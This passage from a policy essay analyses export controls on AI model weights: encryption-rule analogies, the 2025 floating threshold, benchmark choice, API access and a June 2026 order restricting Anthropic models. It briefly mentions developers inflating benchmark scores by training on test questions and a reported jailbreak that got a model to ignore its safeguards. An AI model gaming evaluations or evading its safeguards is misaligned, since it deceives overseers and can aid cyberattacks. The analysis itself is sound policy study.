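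The category of sending, receiving and storing information would cover many products, so Note 4 made exceptions for entertainment, mass broadcasting, copy protection and medical records. A hospital's records system could be exempt from the encryption controls even though all it does is store information.

BIS's examples of excluded products included games, household appliances, robots, fire alarms, weather monitoring and supply chain software. The exclusion for video recording did not cover videoconferencing, and the one for scientific simulation did not cover tools for computing, networking or codebreaking. These limits suggest that officials expected companies to describe communications or security products as something more innocent.

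BIS had decided only that the excluded products raised no national security concern "due to their encryption functionality". A company still had to check whether another part of the control list covered its product. For example, it would check a camera system against the entries for sensors, and a chemical analysis program against those for materials processing. No other entry covered the refrigerator, so it became EAR99.

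The exclusion also covered only the finished product. The encryption chip inside the refrigerator, the source code and the know-how for making it could all remain subject to export controls.

### The positive list

Note 4 was hard to read because it listed the functions that a product must not have. The Wassenaar members agreed in December 2016 to replace it with a list of what they did want to control. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) had issued in September of that year made only editorial changes to Note 4. The new list reached American law on 15 August 2017, when BIS published a rule in the Federal Register that deleted Note 4 and rewrote the hardware entry, 5A002.a. The entry covers encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, or the equivalent, in four groups of products:

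- 5A002.a.1: products with information security as a primary function.
- 5A002.a.2: digital communications and networking systems.
- 5A002.a.3: computers, and other products with storing or processing information as a primary function.
- 5A002.a.4: other products in which encryption supports a secondary function, if a built-in component does the encrypting and the encryption entries would control that component on its own.

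The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the scope of the controls stayed the same, except that 5A002.a.4 released some products whose encryption served a secondary function. One of its examples is an exercise bike with a web browser. The bike would have had trouble meeting Note 4, which required encryption to support a product's primary function, because the browser's encryption has nothing to do with exercise. Under the new wording, the bike is released if its browser meets the Cryptography Note, because the browser would then not be controlled on its own. A car with a built-in mass-market phone is released for the same reason.

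The same approach would suit products that contain AI models. A government that controlled model weights could exempt a car with a built-in chatbot if drivers could already download the same chatbot.

### Laptops, chips and apps

BIS explains the exclusion with pairs of similar products. An ordinary laptop with encryption is under the encryption controls, but a child's laptop that connects securely to a single website for reading lessons is not. BIS treats the ordinary laptop's main function as "general purpose computing" and the child's laptop as a tool for literacy training.

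A chip that gives phones secure Wi-Fi is controlled because it is made for general-purpose communications. BIS says a chip for a utility meter that communicates only with particular meter readers "could be" outside the controls. That caution is understandable, since a chip maker might sell nearly the same design for both purposes.

The last two examples are phone apps. An app for chatting by text, image and video is a communications product, but one that lets a car owner and a mechanic exchange secure messages about a repair is not, because it uses communication only for the repair.

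The two products in each pair may have equally strong encryption, but they differ in how many other things a buyer could do with it. Technical limits restrict the child's laptop to one website and the meter chip to its readers. The car app has a weaker limit, since the owner and the mechanic can presumably type whatever they like. But the app would be of little use to a criminal gang because it connects each member only to a garage. BIS can tolerate occasional misuse because the product is such a poor substitute for the one BIS wants to control.

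### The primary function of a model

Note 4 is easiest to apply to ordinary products that contain a model. A dishwasher, for example, might use a small model to choose the programme for each load. Its primary function is washing dishes, the model supports that function, and a government has little reason to control either.

Model weights are harder to classify because the model is the product. Read literally, the 5A002.a.3 wording about "processing" information would cover every AI model, including weather-forecasting models. BIS evidently doesn't read it that way, since a literal reading would also control a child's laptop. A government would have to write a new list of functions for models, presumably with general-purpose use at the top.

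A developer might object that a general-purpose model has no primary function, since the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, and none of these uses exists to support the others. But BIS's treatment of the ordinary laptop suggests that being useful for almost anything counts as the primary function. On that reading, the exclusion would release narrow models and leave general-purpose ones controlled.

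It would also give developers a reason to present general models as narrow ones. A company could take a general model, instruct it to discuss only car repairs, and sell it inside a repair app. BIS classifies a product by all the encryption it contains, including any it never uses. By the same principle, an app that contained the full weights of a general model would count as a general model. This would be the right result, because a buyer could extract the weights and discard the instructions.

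If the app contains no weights and sends each question to the company's servers, a different part of BIS's guidance applies. When an outside library or another company's product does the encrypting, BIS looks at the encryption the app actually uses. A government could therefore classify this version of the repair app by the answers the app can get from the server. The app is a narrow product if the company limits the server to car repairs, but not if customers can easily get the model to help with something else.

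BIS's exclusion for smart cards has a stricter safeguard. A card can qualify if its encryption works only with certain uncontrolled equipment and the card cannot be reprogrammed for any other use. Few model weights could meet that standard, because fine-tuning is a form of reprogramming. A more practical requirement would be that the model had never learned to do much beyond its primary function. A translation model trained only on pairs of translated sentences has few hidden abilities for a buyer to recover, whereas a general model fine-tuned for translation may have kept most of its other abilities.

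### A translator, a protein designer and a chatbot

Suppose a government controls the weights of three American models and is considering whether to exempt models by primary function or by a mass-market test. The two exclusions give different results for these three.

A translation model that a company trained from scratch and sells as a phone app would qualify for an exclusion like Note 4, because translation is an ordinary civilian function. It would probably also qualify as a mass-market item, since it interests a wide range of people and anyone can install it. The main obstacle would be the ban on user modification.

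The translation model could still be useful to a foreign intelligence agency, which may intercept far more messages than its linguists can read. An exclusion by function doesn't account for such buyers because most people use the product for something else. A model built for that agency alone would fail the mass-market test but still qualify for the exclusion by function.

The chatbot is a general-purpose model that anyone can download. Its generality makes it fail the functional test but helps it under the mass-market test, so a version small enough to run at home could pass the latter if the government relaxed the ban on modification.

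The encryption rules gave operating systems the same mixed treatment. Note 4 named them among the computing products that could not use its exclusion, but BIS listed general-purpose operating systems, along with browsers, as examples of mass-market products. A product's general usefulness was therefore a reason to keep it under the encryption controls in Note 4, but a reason to relax those controls in the mass-market provision.

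The protein-design model proposes new proteins that will fold into a chosen shape or attach to a chosen target. Its users are drug companies and university laboratories. A model this specialised might fail the retail condition, though the exemption for published items could still apply if its developer posted it publicly. The exclusion by function would easily apply because the model's purpose is scientific and medical, and BIS's 2010 examples included both scientific simulation and medical tools.

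Yet a model that can design a protein to attach to a tumour may also help someone design a more effective toxin. The danger here comes from the model's narrow function, so it remains even when the developer truthfully describes the model as a specialised research tool.

Encryption controls seldom had this difficulty. Officials worried about people keeping secrets, and products that helped them do this well were usually security, communications or computing products. Encryption in a fire alarm, by contrast, was of little use to a spy. With AI models, officials worry about several kinds of harm, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some narrow models, such as one built only to find flaws in software, have a primary function very close to one of them.

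A government could deal with this by adding biological design and the discovery of software flaws to its list of controlled functions. It would then have to know in advance which functions were dangerous and revise the list as researchers built new kinds of model. It would also control harmless work, such as the design of better enzymes for washing powder. To avoid that, it would have to measure what each model could do, which would turn the functional test into a capability test.

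The government could instead rely on other entries in the control list, as BIS did with the camera and the chemical analysis program. That works only if an entry already covers the danger. If none does, a protein-design model excluded from the controls on weights would become EAR99, like the refrigerator.

| Model | Exclusion by primary function | Mass-market test |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model, sold as a phone app | Released | Released, if the ban on modification is relaxed |
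| Protein-design model, for laboratories | Released, unless the list names biological design | Probably stays controlled |
| General chatbot, free to download | Stays controlled | Released, if people can run it at home and the ban on modification is relaxed |

Under the encryption rules, an exporter needs only one ground for release from the controls. If the same approach applied to weights, all three models could be exempt, and the controls would apply mainly to general models that developers sell to selected customers. That may suit a government that worries mostly about the strongest closed models, but it would not address the protein-design model.

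If the government required a model to pass both tests, only the translation model would be exempt. The protein designer would stay controlled, but so would the chatbot, which foreigners can already download. Wrongly controlling the chatbot would mainly burden its developer with paperwork and lost sales, but wrongly releasing the protein designer could do irreversible harm. There is therefore a good case for giving biological models their own entry, whatever the government decides about general ones.

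### The European definition of a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes a similar distinction between narrow and general models, though it regulates the European market rather than exports. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. Developers of these models must, among other duties, document how the models work and give information to companies that build on them.

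The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a model's classification does not depend on whether its developer posts the weights publicly or keeps them on its own servers. Coverage depends on the model's generality, while availability affects only what the developer must do. Open release can remove some of the developer's duties, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

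"Significant generality" is vague, so the European Commission offered a rough test in guidelines it published in 2025. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The threshold in the American rule on model weights of the same year was a thousand times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The Commission did not treat its own threshold as decisive. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

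The chatbot is clearly a general-purpose model under this definition. The translation model generates text and might exceed the compute figure, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it resembles the transcription model. The protein designer would also fall outside, since it performs one kind of task and its output is not language. An exclusion modelled on Note 4 gives the same results, including the awkward result.

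The EU has less reason to worry about leaving narrow models out of its definition, because the same Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. A government that borrowed only the definition for an export control would lack those rules. It would also have to drop the definition's exception for models used for research or prototyping before release, because those may be the weights most worth protecting.

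### Commercial recommender systems

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a new exclusion by function in its controls on computing power. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that choose which product or video to show a customer next, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. BIS reasoned that such functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as the uses it wanted to restrict.

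This applies the reasoning of Note 4 to what a customer does with the chips. A Chinese retailer may need enormous computing power to rank its products, but BIS is concerned with training and running advanced models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Without the exclusion, the rule would also have restricted a large and mostly harmless business.

The exclusion is nevertheless harder to apply than the one for refrigerators. The chips are as general-purpose as a laptop, and a data centre that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. Some companies also build recommender systems from the same kinds of model that power chatbots, so an outsider may struggle to tell the two apart.

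BIS addressed part of this difficulty by applying the rule to later changes of use. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever holds the chips may need a licence if a data centre later begins to supply computing above the threshold for a restricted purpose, even if they had no part in the original export. The data centre's operator can ask customers what they are doing, watch for unusual patterns of use and cut customers off. A developer that has exported a narrow model's weights has no comparable way to discover that a buyer has retrained them for something else.

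## The 2025 US rule that exempted closed models weaker than the best open one

The United States has put model weights on its control list only once, in a January 2025 BIS rule that used availability to decide which weights to exempt. The rule created ECCN 4E091, which required a licence to export the weights of the largest models. It exempted weights that anyone could download, as well as closed models that, by the rule's measure, were weaker than the best downloadable one.

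The entry covered any model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, and the licence requirement applied worldwide. Officials would have reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal, or of approval for the eighteen partner countries and territories. A licence exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country receive weights without an individual licence if they met security conditions. They could keep the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, such as China.

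The entry also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Without this provision, an American developer could have avoided the control by training its model overseas.

For closed developers, much of this was about where they could put their servers. BIS acknowledged that American companies might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A company that could show its model was exempt could install it in any data centre, subject to the usual prohibitions on particular customers and uses.

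### Counting operations

The count included all the arithmetic of training, including later fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and cleaning the data. BIS worked through a simple case. When a model processes one piece of data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations, so a model with *N* weights that trains on *D* pieces of data takes:

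6 × *N* × *D* operations

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold.

Developers could have used distillation to get around this count, so BIS added a rule for data generated by another model. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

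The availability of a model's weights also affected how the rule counted training compute. Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half of them on unpublished text generated by its own closed model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's total would exceed 2 × 10²⁶, putting it over the threshold. If the company had used an open-weight model to generate the same text, only the operations used to generate it would have been added, and the small model would almost certainly have stayed below the threshold.

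### Published weights and models built on them

Note 1 to the entry excluded "published" weights, as section 734.7 defines the term, however capable the model. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exclusion initially exempted few if any models from control. BIS also said that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". It cited translation software that small companies had built from open models, and noted that outside researchers can examine a model's risks more easily when they have its weights.

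Note 1 also covered closed models that companies made by training a published one further. The limit on this extra training was 25 per cent or a fixed number of operations, whichever was higher, but BIS gave two figures for that number. It was 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble, where BIS explained the rule, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry itself, which was the binding text. The preamble's figure looks like a slip, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶.

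The wording was also ambiguous. It set the allowance at 25 per cent of the operations "defined in Note 2", but 4E091 had two notes with that number, one defining an operation and the other setting the exemption for weaker closed models. If the rule meant the first, the allowance was a quarter of the training operations, and if it meant the second, a quarter of the exemption's threshold.

Either way, the allowance was generous. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 29 days to complete 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS described this as a relatively small amount of extra training, which is true compared with the computing needed to train a frontier model. But a company could use that much computing to change a model far more than adapting it for legal translation would require.

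### The floating threshold in Note 2

The exemption for closed models depended on how many operations someone would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. If a closed model had taken fewer operations than that to train, 4E091 did not control it. The rule measured capability by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of what models can do.

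This number works as a floating threshold, since it rises when someone publishes a better model. It could never lower the fixed one, because a model below 10²⁶ operations was outside the entry in any case. If *C* is the number of operations that count towards a closed model and *T* is the floating threshold, exporting the model required authorisation when:

*C* ≥ the larger of 10²⁶ and *T*

First suppose that published methods could reproduce the best open model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The floating threshold is then below the fixed one and has no effect, so a developer whose closed model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations still needs authorisation.

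Then another developer publishes a much better model, which would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match. 4E091 no longer applies to the first developer's model, even though that model has not changed.

| Operations used for the closed model | Best open model equivalent to 5 × 10²⁵ | Best open model equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Exempt |
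| 2.9 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Exempt |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The publisher of the best open model could be foreign, so a Chinese company's release could determine what an American company could export. This is how a test of foreign availability should work. But the 1979 Act required officials to find that foreign products were comparable and plentiful before they dropped a control, while Note 2 wrote the exemption into the entry, so it applied without such a finding.

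### Who decided

The preamble assigned the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to identify the most powerful open model. Under the entry, a company could classify its own model by relying on BIS guidance or on any technical opinion the two bodies had published. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

Self-classification was thus narrower here than for encryption. A browser's maker knows how it sells the browser and whether users can change it. A closed model's developer knows how many operations it used, but applying Note 2 also required a judgement about somebody else's model. A company that relied on its own estimate of the floating threshold, without official guidance, would not have followed either route.

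Each time a strong open model appeared, officials would have had to test it, compare it with earlier ones and convert the result into a count of training operations. Any delay would have kept American models under export controls after foreigners could download an equally good open model.

### BIS's reasons

BIS argued that people who wanted to misuse AI would have "no incentive to divert" a closed model when a more powerful open one was publicly available. Diversion means moving an item from an approved user to a forbidden one. Stealing or smuggling closed weights is riskier than downloading open ones, so the argument is sound as long as the open model is at least as good for the thief's purpose.

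BIS also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, which would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective. The rule was meant to slow the spread of the newest models so that people could study each generation and prepare safeguards before the weights reached the rest of the world, not to keep any particular level of capability secret forever. A floating threshold makes sense for that purpose, because a fixed one would become a burden on old models.

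The same reasoning explains why BIS did not set a higher fixed threshold. Nobody in January 2025 knew how good open models would be two years later. In the 1990s, officials repeatedly raised the export limits on computer speed because computers on the market kept exceeding them. Note 2 would in principle have raised the threshold for AI models without a new rule each time.

### Improvements in training methods

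In the preamble, BIS said it would exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The control list entry instead compared the number of operations used to train the models, and the two tests can give different results for the same model.

Suppose the floating threshold is 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a company has a private training method twice as efficient as anything published. It trains a closed model with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which other developers would need 5 × 10²⁶ to match. Note 2 exempts this model, even though it is well ahead of anything the public can download. BIS knew that closed developers kept efficient methods private, so such cases would have been common.

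The rule can also wrongly control a model that is weaker than the open one. If another company uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a badly designed model that turns out worse than the open one, that model stays controlled, even though a thief would have no use for it. A small, weak model distilled from a closed model trained with that many operations also stays controlled, because the large model's operations count towards the small one's total.

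Improvements in published training methods cause a different problem. If researchers publish a technique that halves the computation needed for training, someone can match the best open model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶. Unless the rule provided for this, the floating threshold would fall by half. A company could then need a licence for a model it had been lawfully sending abroad, even though the model had not changed.

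BIS avoided this by stating that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This gave exporters certainty, but the threshold no longer corresponded to a fixed level of capability. A closed developer can use the new technique in a training run just below 3 × 10²⁶ operations and get an exempt model about as good as one that would previously have taken 6 × 10²⁶.

BIS could have avoided most of this by comparing benchmark scores directly, as the preamble implied. It may have preferred counting training operations because developers choose a computing budget before training starts, so they can predict whether they will need a licence. They learn a model's scores only when training ends. Predictability helps them plan data centres, but using operations means the rule doesn't make the performance comparison that justified the exemption.

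### Which benchmarks to use

The entry did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, is something like the required aggregate. It combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. But an index that is a sensible choice today may be a poor one next year, and different indexes produce different results.

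*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Dborin measured how many months open models were behind closed ones on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The gap had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. The title was partly a joke, because the average gap across 18 of the company's measures had stayed just under five months throughout.

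Officials could have said they were following Note 2 whichever measure they used, but those using the first would have expected to exempt nearly every closed model by this winter, while those using the second would have expected no change.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects when it was designed. Old tests are a particular problem for Note 2. Once the best open and closed models both get nearly everything right, the test cannot measure the difference between them, and the open model appears to have caught up.

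Developers can also train a model to do well on the tests. They may include the questions in the training data, by accident or on purpose, or practise on so many similar problems that the score no longer reflects general ability. An inflated score for an open model would raise the floating threshold for everybody. Officials could correct the mistake later, but closed weights that companies had already exported would remain abroad. (A developer might even release a model in order to raise the threshold.)

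The tests are also not always sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed several benchmarks in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because they came with too little information.

### Equal averages and one dangerous skill

Suppose an open model scores 80 on each of five tests, covering writing, mathematics, law, medicine and hacking. A closed model scores 75 on the first four and 100 on hacking. Both average 80, so they count as equally capable on an aggregate measure, even though a criminal who wants to hack into a bank has more reason to steal the closed one.

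BIS's argument about incentives fails here even if officials choose and run the benchmarks well, because an average measures how useful a model is across many tasks, and a thief may care about only one.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that this happens in practice. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have been about four months behind closed ones on average, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A five-month-old closed model would therefore typically have lost its general lead but still be ahead of every open model at hacking, so a rule based on an aggregate score would exempt it too early.

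The scores behind this comparison are close. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, had 162 and 165. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the two-point gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of a real difference, though the eleven-point gap between GLM-5.3 and the leaders is stronger evidence.

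Moonshot weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out the following month, while keeping it strong at ordinary work. Under Note 2, an open model like this would raise the average and so exempt closed models whose hacking skills had not been weakened. As open developers get better at removing a dangerous skill, the average becomes a worse guide to what thieves can already get.

A government could fix this by exempting a closed model only if it is weaker than the best open one in every dangerous field, not just on average. The government would need good tests for each field and would have to decide how to treat fields that nobody had thought to test. It might also have to compare each closed model with several open ones, since the best open model for biology may not be the best for hacking.

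### Non-enforcement and rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster write that the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

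Most of the rule concerned chips, not weights. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and limited how much computing power most countries could import. BIS left Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, among others, off its list of close partners. These provisions gave foreign governments much more to object to than Note 2, which relaxed a control. The protests are therefore weak evidence that anyone opposed the floating threshold.

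4E091 remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months, although BIS had said it would not apply the rule. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid, because some restated earlier guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when it formally rescinded most of the rule and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, the rescission included 4E091 itself and several licence exceptions. Two provisions on chips survived: a licence exception for chip manufacturers, and the worldwide extension of American control over certain foreign-made chips.

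The November rule's limits on foreign data centres are meant to reduce some of the same dangers by restricting who can train and run advanced models, but no control-list entry for weights replaced 4E091.

The rule never operated, so nobody knows how often officials would have updated the floating threshold or how companies would have responded to it. The evidence for the problems with Note 2 therefore comes only from its wording and from later data about models.

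### The gap in December 2026

The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo with 323, which put it 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger.

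Other measures show a similar gap between the best open and closed models. Mozilla put it at five points on Epoch AI's index on 1 September, compared with an average of eight. Mozilla also fitted its own trend to data from METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, and found a gap of 4.4 months. So the best open models are about three to five months behind in general ability, and somewhat further behind in cybersecurity.

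The gap when an open model is released matters more for Note 2, because that is when closed models would become exempt. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and K3.1 Pro was 64.

If the exemption had depended on capability, as the preamble described it, the control on a model like Claude Fable 5.1 would have lasted about 64 days after its public release. Many companies would have waited. For chips, BIS had planned for a longer lag, setting the limits for approved foreign data centres about twelve months, or one generation, behind the computing it expected the most advanced models to need. Two months is little time for researchers to study a model's risks, though it may be long enough to repair some of the software flaws a new model can find.

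### What Note 2 would exempt today

Which closed models are exempt depends on whether one follows the preamble or the entry. Under the preamble's test, a closed model is exempt if it is less powerful than Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, that covers every closed model publicly available before September 2026. The table uses Raschka's measure where it can and Epoch AI's October scores for models that Raschka does not rank, assuming the two indexes would rank them in roughly the same order.

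| Closed model | Comparison with the best open model | Result under the preamble's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Older than the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro | Exempt |
| Claude Fable 5 | Older than the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro | Exempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About level | Borderline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About level, since it ties with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index | Borderline |
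| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Three points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index | Controlled |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 31 points ahead on the Progress Index | Controlled |

The table leaves out the fixed threshold. Any of these models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have been free regardless.

If only American open models counted, the best one would be Amazon Ergo. Claude Fable 5 would then be borderline instead of clearly exempt, and the exemption would cover closed models only up to early June.

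All of this assumes that Kimi's weights count as published. 许 (2026) describes Kimi K3's licence in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停*. A company that offers the model as an online service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve consecutive months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. These terms restrict what large companies do with the weights, not who may download them, so K3's weights probably count as published. If K3.1 Pro's licence banned redistribution, its weights might not count, and the exemption would depend on the next-best open model.

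The entry's own test depends on the number of training operations, which is much harder to find. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from 腾讯科技, the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent, Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train the model. Since BIS counted only the operations performed in training, the formula should use the smaller figure. At 6 × 104 billion operations per token, K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

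That would be an enormous amount of text. If Moonshot used 50 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the main training run took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Later training added to this, and K3.1 Pro had much more of it, so the total could be several times higher. But it is quite possible that Moonshot built the best open model in the world with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

In that case, Note 2 might exempt nothing. If published methods can produce a model as good as K3.1 Pro for less than 10²⁶ operations, the floating threshold is below the fixed one and has no effect. Claude Fable 5 would need authorisation if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, even though anyone can download a better model.

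The qualification about published methods makes this even harder to settle. Moonshot released a 47-page technical report, and according to Tencent's explainer, Moonshot's design made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. But Moonshot did not release all of its training data or its full training process, so an exporter could argue that the most efficient *published* methods are less efficient than the ones Moonshot used, and that matching K3.1 Pro with them would take well over 10²⁶ operations. To check that argument, officials would have to estimate how many operations would be needed for a training run that nobody has carried out.

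## Whether wide API access makes a model publicly available

The 2025 rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, but it took no account of whether anyone could use a closed model through an API. A developer with millions of API customers could reasonably object that its model was treated as less available than open weights that few people have the hardware to run.

Whether wide API access makes a model publicly available depends on what the government is trying to decide. It may have a question about legal definitions, such as whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received an export, or whether a developer that offers the model to everyone has published it. It may also want to know whether a control would withhold anything from an adversary who can already use the model, which the definitions do little to answer.

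### Using software without receiving it

In January 2009 BIS answered a company's questions about cloud computing, in which customers run programs over the internet on somebody else's machines. It said that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of the customer's results, such as an engine part design that a foreign engineer created on rented American computers and then downloaded.

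The opinion left one restriction on the service itself. Americans may not knowingly help with missile work in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere, even through a service that exports nothing. They also count as knowing if they are aware that such a use is highly probable. The same restriction would apply to a company selling API access.

According to a summary by the lawyer DeButts, BIS concluded in a second opinion in 2011 that a cloud company could let foreign technicians maintain its servers without making a deemed export of the customer files stored on them. The company might still need a licence if the technicians had access to other controlled technology.

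The closest precedent for AI models is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with finished programs that customers use on a server and never download. BIS found no export of software, since the customer only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It applied this even to encryption products that needed a licence for sale to many foreign governments, so a ministry of one of those governments could use such a program on an American server without a licence, although the seller would have needed one to send the ministry a copy. BIS added that there might be an export of technology in such cases, but did not explain when.

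A foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server has no copy to take apart, alter or pass on, and the provider can end the session. While the session lasts, though, the foreigner uses the program exactly as if it were installed at home, which was the objection raised in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*.

BIS used similar reasoning in 2016 for files stored in the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a company can keep controlled technology on most foreign servers without exporting it if it encrypts the file end to end by approved methods. The export happens when the company gives someone abroad the password or key. An export therefore seems to require that a foreigner can access the item itself.

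The 2025 rule on model weights fitted this pattern, since it put no new restriction on API access.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department took a different position in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, which arrived three days after the company launched Fable 5. The order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone the night the order arrived.

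Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

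The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The two models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some basis for worrying about those users, but it is much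 harder to see how section 744.22 covers a civilian user in Canada, such as an accountant.

The government relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed under the order. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

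Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new assessment of the risks and did not concede that BIS lacked the authority. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter beforehand because such letters don't require it. He also said that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

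Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, was an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claims, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

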